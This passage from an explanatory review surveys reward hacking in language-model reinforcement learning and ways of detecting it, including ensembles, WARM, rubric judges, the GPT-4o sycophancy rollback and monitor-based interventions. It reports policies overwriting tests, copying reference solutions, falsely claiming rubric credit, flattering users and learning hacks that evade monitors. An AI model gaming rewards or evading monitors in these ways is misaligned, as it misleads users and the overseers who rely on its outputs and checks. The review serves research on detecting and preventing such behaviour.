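Quan and colleagues also show why detectors need testing on unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect hacks in five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 before fine-tuning to 0.895, but the score on one dataset fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A version trained on all six reached 0.997 on new examples from the same datasets, but only 0.445 on the multiple-choice section, which is worse than guessing.

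None of the six detectors used reward-model uncertainty or a latent-space test like MOP. The benchmark is also not well suited to evaluating these methods, because many of its exploits target test files or grading programs instead of a learned reward model, and MOP needs responses from the starting model for comparison.

### Finding the step where hacking begins

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can find when hacking begins in a training run. In rubric-based training, a language model acts as a judge and scores each response against written criteria, and that score is the reward. The researchers added a second judge that gave a bonus of 0.5 for a planted feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained the policy on the sum of the score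 and the bonus, and used the first judge's score alone to measure quality.

The experiments used eight training runs of Qwen3-4B, on instruction following and health questions, each with one planted feature. Hacking appeared in six of them. The reference onset was the first step at which two smoothed signals were both high: the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses that contained the feature. Where 12 pairs of thresholds, specified in advance, gave different onsets, the most common one was used. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. The choice of thresholds made little difference in most runs, but for the format feature the candidate onsets ranged from step 301 to step 443.

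The quality measure is itself a language model's score, but separate benchmarks support it. After training on instruction following with a bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 23.7 on a benchmark with strict, checkable instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better answer, the self-praising policy scored higher (10.5 compared with 8.5), so a reader relying on that benchmark alone would have concluded that hacking improved the model. The researchers suspect that the judge model was biased toward the hacked style.

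The detectors received the prompts, responses, criteria and combined scores, but not the separate quality score. The researchers' own detector was a language-model agent that could compare checkpoints, form a hypothesis about the exploit and write code to test it. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents given the same files were off by 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read a few responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

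These results show that an agent can reconstruct what happened in a finished run. They don't show how early it would detect hacking during training, because it could compare early responses with later ones that would not yet exist. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't measure the false-alarm rate. The two runs in which the policy never exploited the planted feature would have been natural controls.

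The onset times suggest that lead time will be hardest to get where it matters most, on exploits that accompany good answers. In the instruction-following runs, the words that earned a bonus were slightly more common in successful responses early in training, and hacking began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful responses, and hacking began only at step 478. Exploits that accompany good answers earn reward from the start and are also harder to tell apart from real improvement.

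Wang, Hao and colleagues did not test reward-model uncertainty or MOP either. Their environment would suit such a test because it records responses throughout training, along with a separate quality score. Researchers could train an ensemble or an InfoRM model on comparisons for the same tasks, score the saved responses, and see whether disagreement or MOP rose before the reference onset. The blessings would be a hard case, because a medical answer that ends with a kind wish is fluent and on topic and might not look like an outlier.

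## Why production training rarely uses these detectors

Companies that train large language models publish only part of their training methods, but several describe the rewards they use. Reward-model uncertainty hardly appears in those descriptions. This is partly because ensembles require extra compute. A bigger reason is probably that developers now rely less on the kind of reward model researchers designed these detectors for.

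### What developers report

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the training that comes closest to the methods covered so far. Google trained these open models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters, with rewards based on the results of running code, known answers to maths problems, and scores from reward models trained on human feedback. For the human feedback it used WARM (weight-averaged reward models), which trains several reward models and averages their weights to make a single model.

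According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google trained its translation models with an ensemble that includes a model trained on ratings of translation errors, an automatic rater of naturalness and a general-purpose reward model. These measure different qualities, so their scores can differ even when none of them is uncertain. For example, an accurate but stilted translation could score well for accuracy and poorly for naturalness.

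Two Chinese developers use generative reward models, which are language models that judge responses, often against a rubric. Moonshot AI used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, partly to prevent reward hacking, according to its *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with the policy itself as judge. Training improves both the policy's judging and its writing. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but if the policy overrates some kind of answer when judging, it may also write more answers of that kind.

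JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, avoided the problem by choosing tasks for which a program can check every answer. Its *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team therefore did not have to train a reward model whose noise could dominate training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed public account of how the company trains and tests updates to GPT-4o.

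| Source | Reward where no automatic check exists | What could limit hacking |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | Reward models trained on human feedback | Averaging the reward models' weights |
| *TranslateGemma Technical Report* | Translation metrics and a general reward model | Several different metrics |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Generative reward models | Several alternative rubrics |
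| *DeepSeek-V4* | The policy, judging against rubrics | Training the policy to judge better |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | None needed | No learned reward model to exploit |
| OpenAI | A mix of signals, including users' ratings | Automated tests, expert testers and user trials |

The reward descriptions in these documents do not mention an uncertainty penalty, an alarm based on disagreement or an outlier test like MOP. The companies may still use such methods but not disclose them, because they are trade secrets or seem too routine to mention. Five developers are also a small sample, and practice at Anthropic, Meta or NVIDIA may differ.

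Moonshot's penalty resembles the one described earlier, but it limits the size of each update, not the total distance from the starting model. It penalises the squared log-ratio between the policy being updated and the previous policy, which generated the responses. Suppose 100 updates each move the policy by 0.01 nats in the same direction. If the square roots of these divergences add up, as Gao and colleagues assumed for their own calculation, the total is (100 × 0.1)², or 100 nats.

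### Weight averaging in Gemma 3

WARM is the only method in the table that grew directly out of research on reward-model ensembles. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model. They varied the data order, settings such as the learning rate, and the checkpoint of the supervised model from which each run began. They then averaged the models' corresponding weights to produce a single reward model.

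Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay similar enough that averaging their weights produces a single model about as accurate as an ensemble that averages their scores. The averaged model needs no more memory during reinforcement learning than an ordinary reward model. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually doesn't produce a working model.

In WARM's summarisation experiment, a policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the same large language model that had labelled the training comparisons, so its biases counted as correct. WARM delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the fall in quality further but did not raise peak quality.

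Ramé and colleagues explain WARM's robustness with a simplified model. Suppose that each training run picks up a certain feature with probability p, and then uses it in the reward. With many runs,

weight of the feature in an ensemble's average score = p

weight of the feature after averaging the networks' weights = p²

The square arises because averaging shrinks the feature twice, once where the network detects it and once where the last layer rewards it. A feature that appears in 20% of runs keeps a weight of 0.2 in the ensemble but only 0.04 in WARM. This helps when labels are noisy, because each run memorises somewhat different mistakes. With 25% of the training labels swapped, WARM reproduced far fewer of the wrong ones than the ensemble did.

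A bias that every run learns has p = 1, so its weight is 1 under both methods. The researchers accept that if every reward model relies mainly on a summary's length, WARM probably will too. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM, InfoRM and a third method on reward models that had learned to prefer a biased kind of response. The bias grew during PPO with all three methods, and fastest with WARM.

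Weight averaging also loses the disagreement signal, because the averaged model produces only one score. Ramé and colleagues list this among WARM's limitations, along with the need for shared pretraining. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensembles resisted hacking best when their members were pretrained differently, but WARM cannot combine such members.

A developer using WARM could still recover some of the signal by keeping the individual reward models from before the averaging and using them to score a few hundred responses from each checkpoint. The post-training section of the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes no such check. The check would still be weak, because reward models with shared pretraining make many of the same mistakes.

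### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble's memory and computation grow in proportion to its size. Five reward models with 70 billion parameters each, stored at two bytes per parameter, take 700 gigabytes, compared with 140 for one. In the WARM experiments, the researchers averaged the weights of up to ten reward models but ran the competing ensemble with only two "for computational reasons".

The extra computation is a smaller obstacle than the extra memory. Processing a token takes a language model about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If all the models are the same size, generating a response, scoring it under the starting model and updating the policy take 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 operations per parameter and token. Each reward model adds 2, so going from one reward model to five raises the total by two-thirds, from 12 to 20. The increase in time should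 be smaller, because the policy generates tokens one at a time while a reward model processes the whole response at once.

Researchers can run several reward models in small experiments. In the energy-loss experiments, Miao and colleagues used five for each ensemble baseline. The shared-model ensembles described earlier need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads.

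The extra compute required is a good explanation for the absence of full ensembles, but a poor one for the absence of every uncertainty estimate, because a developer who already trains a conventional reward model could log the last-layer variance with almost no extra compute. The compute argument is stronger for generative reward models, which may write out their reasoning before giving a score, so each additional score requires generating that text again.

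### Thresholds that expire

A detector calibrated on one reward model may be useless on the next. A retrained InfoRM model has a different latent space, so the mean, covariance matrix and cut-off must be recomputed. The same problem affects ensemble spread and the Auditor from Beigi and colleagues.

Reward signals change often in production. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within a year of its launch in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, and often many small adjustments that OpenAI tested separately before combining them. The company says it is always experimenting with new reward signals.

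Recalibrating for false alarms is fairly easy, because held-out responses from the starting model are enough to set a new cut-off. Estimating how many hacks the detector will catch is harder, because that requires labelled hacks of the new reward model, and few exist until a policy has learned to exploit it. Hacks of the previous reward model may be misleading if the new one has different flaws.

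Even with a known false-alarm rate, alarms take work to check. At a rate of 5%, a training step with 256 honest responses produces about 13 false alarms, or more than 5,000 over 400 steps. If hacks are rare, most alarms are false, as the earlier calculation with the Auditor's error rates showed. A team that has to explain an unclear alarm before every release may reasonably prefer a test whose results are easy to interpret.

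### Small models as evidence

The published experiments also use much smaller models than the largest ones in production. The MOP experiments used language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the comparison by Ono and colleagues used policies with 1 to 3 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token.

Model size could make detectors either more or less useful. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models delayed the fall in quality, which leaves less for a detector to catch. But a more capable policy may find exploits that a small one never would. If a detector has been tested only on small models, that is a reason to test it further before relying on it in an expensive run, but it does not show that the detector would fail there.

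### Stopping early and asking again

The simplest alternative is to save checkpoints, compare their quality and release the best one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In one experiment, 4-billion-parameter policies learned from generative reward models of the same size that reasoned before giving a verdict. The experiment used an independent gold measure to rate the policies on an Elo scale.

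| Reward model | Policy's highest rating | Policy's rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for judging | 803 | 501 |
| Off the shelf | Below 803 | 542 |

The policy trained against this reward model was far better at its peak, but a developer who looked only at step 460 would conclude that training the reward model had made things worse. If the ratings follow the usual Elo formula, a 302-point gap means the peak version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. The same work found that the reward model with the highest accuracy on a fixed test did not always produce the best policy, so testing the reward model beforehand could not replace checking the policy.

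Comparing checkpoints directly takes few judgements. With 400 comparisons between two checkpoints, the standard error of the win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. If the newer checkpoint wins only 45%, two standard errors below an even split, the developer has direct evidence that quality has fallen. After an uncertainty alarm, which is only indirect evidence, the developer would probably want those comparisons anyway before stopping the run.

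Developers can also use new human comparisons to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses. Ramé and colleagues note that this makes the reward model more reliable but requires a constant supply of human labels. An uncertainty signal could reduce the number of labels needed by helping to select which checkpoints or responses people should judge, a more modest use than detecting hacking without human judgment.

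New judgements help only if the judges dislike the hack. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when they like it.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

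The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

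OpenAI had several signals before the launch:

| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Dedicated test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become a release test. The only warning came from the experts' doubts. OpenAI weighed these against the favourable numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

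Reward-model uncertainty would probably not have detected the problem. The thumbs-up ratings were real, so a reward model trained on them could predict approval confidently and correctly. A distance measure might have risen, but every update changes the model, and this one included several intended changes that would also have raised the measure.

Comparing the reward signals with one another looks more promising. If the thumbs-up score had risen during training while the primary score stalled or fell, the team would have had a reason to read the responses that caused the split. Because the two scores come from different sources of judgement, disagreement between them can reveal a bias that copies of one reward model share. OpenAI does not report whether anyone made this comparison, and the two scores might have risen together.

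OpenAI's remedies did not involve uncertainty estimates. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics look good, and planned an opt-in trial phase for users who want to give feedback. A test for a specific problem is easy to interpret and can catch errors that a reward model makes confidently. But it can catch only problems that somebody has thought to test for, so OpenAI also resolved to give more weight to expert testers.

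### Rewards without a conventional reward model

When the reward comes from an automatic check, most of these detectors have nothing to measure. A program passes its tests or fails them, so there are no learned scores that could disagree. The reward can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that a check on the final answer doesn't assess how the policy reached it, so a lucky guess with made-up reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

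*Kevin* (2025) describes such exploits in training a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. An early, smaller policy often copied the reference solution it was supposed to replace. A stronger one did some of the work but left the slowest and most valuable operations to the existing library. The team used a more capable starting model and then gave zero reward to any response that called the library's functions. Once the team knew about the exploit, blocking it was more useful than estimating uncertainty about it.

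The team also explains why difficult tasks encourage hacking. GRPO calculates a response's advantage by comparing its reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Suppose a hack earns 1 and the other 15 responses in a group of 16 fail and earn 0. The group's average is 0.0625 and its standard deviation is 0.242, so the hack's advantage is 0.9375/0.242, or about 3.9. If eight responses had succeeded, each would have had an advantage of 1. When the policy cannot solve a problem honestly, training therefore reinforces a lone successful hack very strongly.

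Rubrics cover qualities that no program can check, but they can fail in two ways. First, a judge may give credit for a criterion that the response does not meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) detects this error by comparing the training judge with stronger ones, so disagreement between judges is a useful signal here. Second, the rubric may leave something out. The trained policy beat its starting model when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when the same class of judges compared the responses without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual drift and irrelevance.

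In the second case, the judges could all be certain, and right, that a response met the criteria, so asking more judges the same question would not reveal the problem. Judging responses without the rubric did reveal it, which is a strong argument for doing so occasionally.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) shows an even simpler exploit. During training, one policy increasingly added statements that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the requested explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of prompt groups, so the scores in those groups had no spread and the rubric could no longer rank the responses. The share of groups with perfect scores is easy to log, but it would also rise if the answers had become excellent. The researchers instead searched for phrases claiming success and had a second judge regrade those responses and quote the text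 that supported each criterion.

### Monitors that read the transcript

A more general substitute is a monitor, often a language model that reads the policy's responses, and sometimes its reasoning, for signs of hacking. It can work whether the reward comes from tests, rubrics or human preferences. It can also describe what it found. If it flags a transcript in which the policy tampers with a test, the developer can see what to repair, whereas high variance doesn't identify the cause.

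*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists several hacks that developers have reported from their own models. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins unusually often, and an Anthropic model cheated on machine-learning tasks by using the test data. A reader of the transcripts could recognise either hack without knowing how certain the reward was.

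They also cite Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning as evidence that a model that learns to hack can become misaligned in broader ways. They say the researchers had to prime the model to hack by prompting or fine-tuning it. Priming requires some idea of the exploit in advance, so the study is weaker evidence about how a developer would discover an unknown exploit.

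Wong and colleagues wanted hacks that emerged without priming. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings: programming problems where the policy could overwrite the tests, medical questions where agreeing with a mistaken patient earned partial credit, and short biographies where extra facts could earn reward even if some were false. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds. The two monitors were a probe on the policy's activations and Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model that read the responses.

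Simply penalising flagged responses worked badly. In the programming setting, policies still learned to hack in most runs with either monitor. They learned to produce hacks that the monitors missed, although both monitors had been accurate before training. OpenAI researchers had already found in 2025 that penalising a policy when a monitor flags its reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and make the reasoning less revealing.

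A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its value during training. The researchers simulated monitors that made random mistakes, which the policy could not learn to exploit. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

The incentives are easy to work out for random mistakes. In the programming setting, passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. Take a penalty of 3 points, a monitor that is right 90% of the time, and a policy that solves 35% of problems honestly:

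expected reward for hacking = 3 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

expected reward for an honest attempt = 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty earns more reward here, but hacking would earn more if the monitor's accuracy fell below 82.5%. If the policy could solve half the problems, that threshold would be 75%. This fits another of the study's results, that easier problems made hacking less common. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems learned to hack, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set.

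More capable judges held up better, even though all the judges had performed about equally well on a fixed test. Keeping a judge out of training only partly protected its accuracy. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges the policy had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. A reward model that a developer reserves for monitoring could also lose much of its accuracy, even if it never affects the reward.

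How a developer uses the monitor also matters. Penalties have to be large or frequent enough to outweigh the reward from hacking, but when they dominate the total reward, the policy learns mainly to satisfy the monitor. Dropping flagged responses from training, instead of penalising them, kept the policy's activations readable to the probe, though hacks the probe already missed stayed in the training data. Dropping responses brought no benefit with the language-model judge.

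The researchers then lowered the alarm thresholds and used easier problems for both monitors. They also switched to a more capable judge and, when using the probe, dropped flagged responses. With these changes, both monitors reduced sycophancy in the medical setting to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The improved judge also suppressed false facts in the biographies, where the basic judge had had no effect. The probe helped only slightly there. It had caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

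These results come from one small model that answered without visible reasoning, in settings where the researchers knew the loopholes and could label every hack. No method removed hacking entirely without reducing performance. The study did not include reward-model uncertainty, which would have had little to detect in the medical setting because a fixed rule gave the sycophantic answers their half point.
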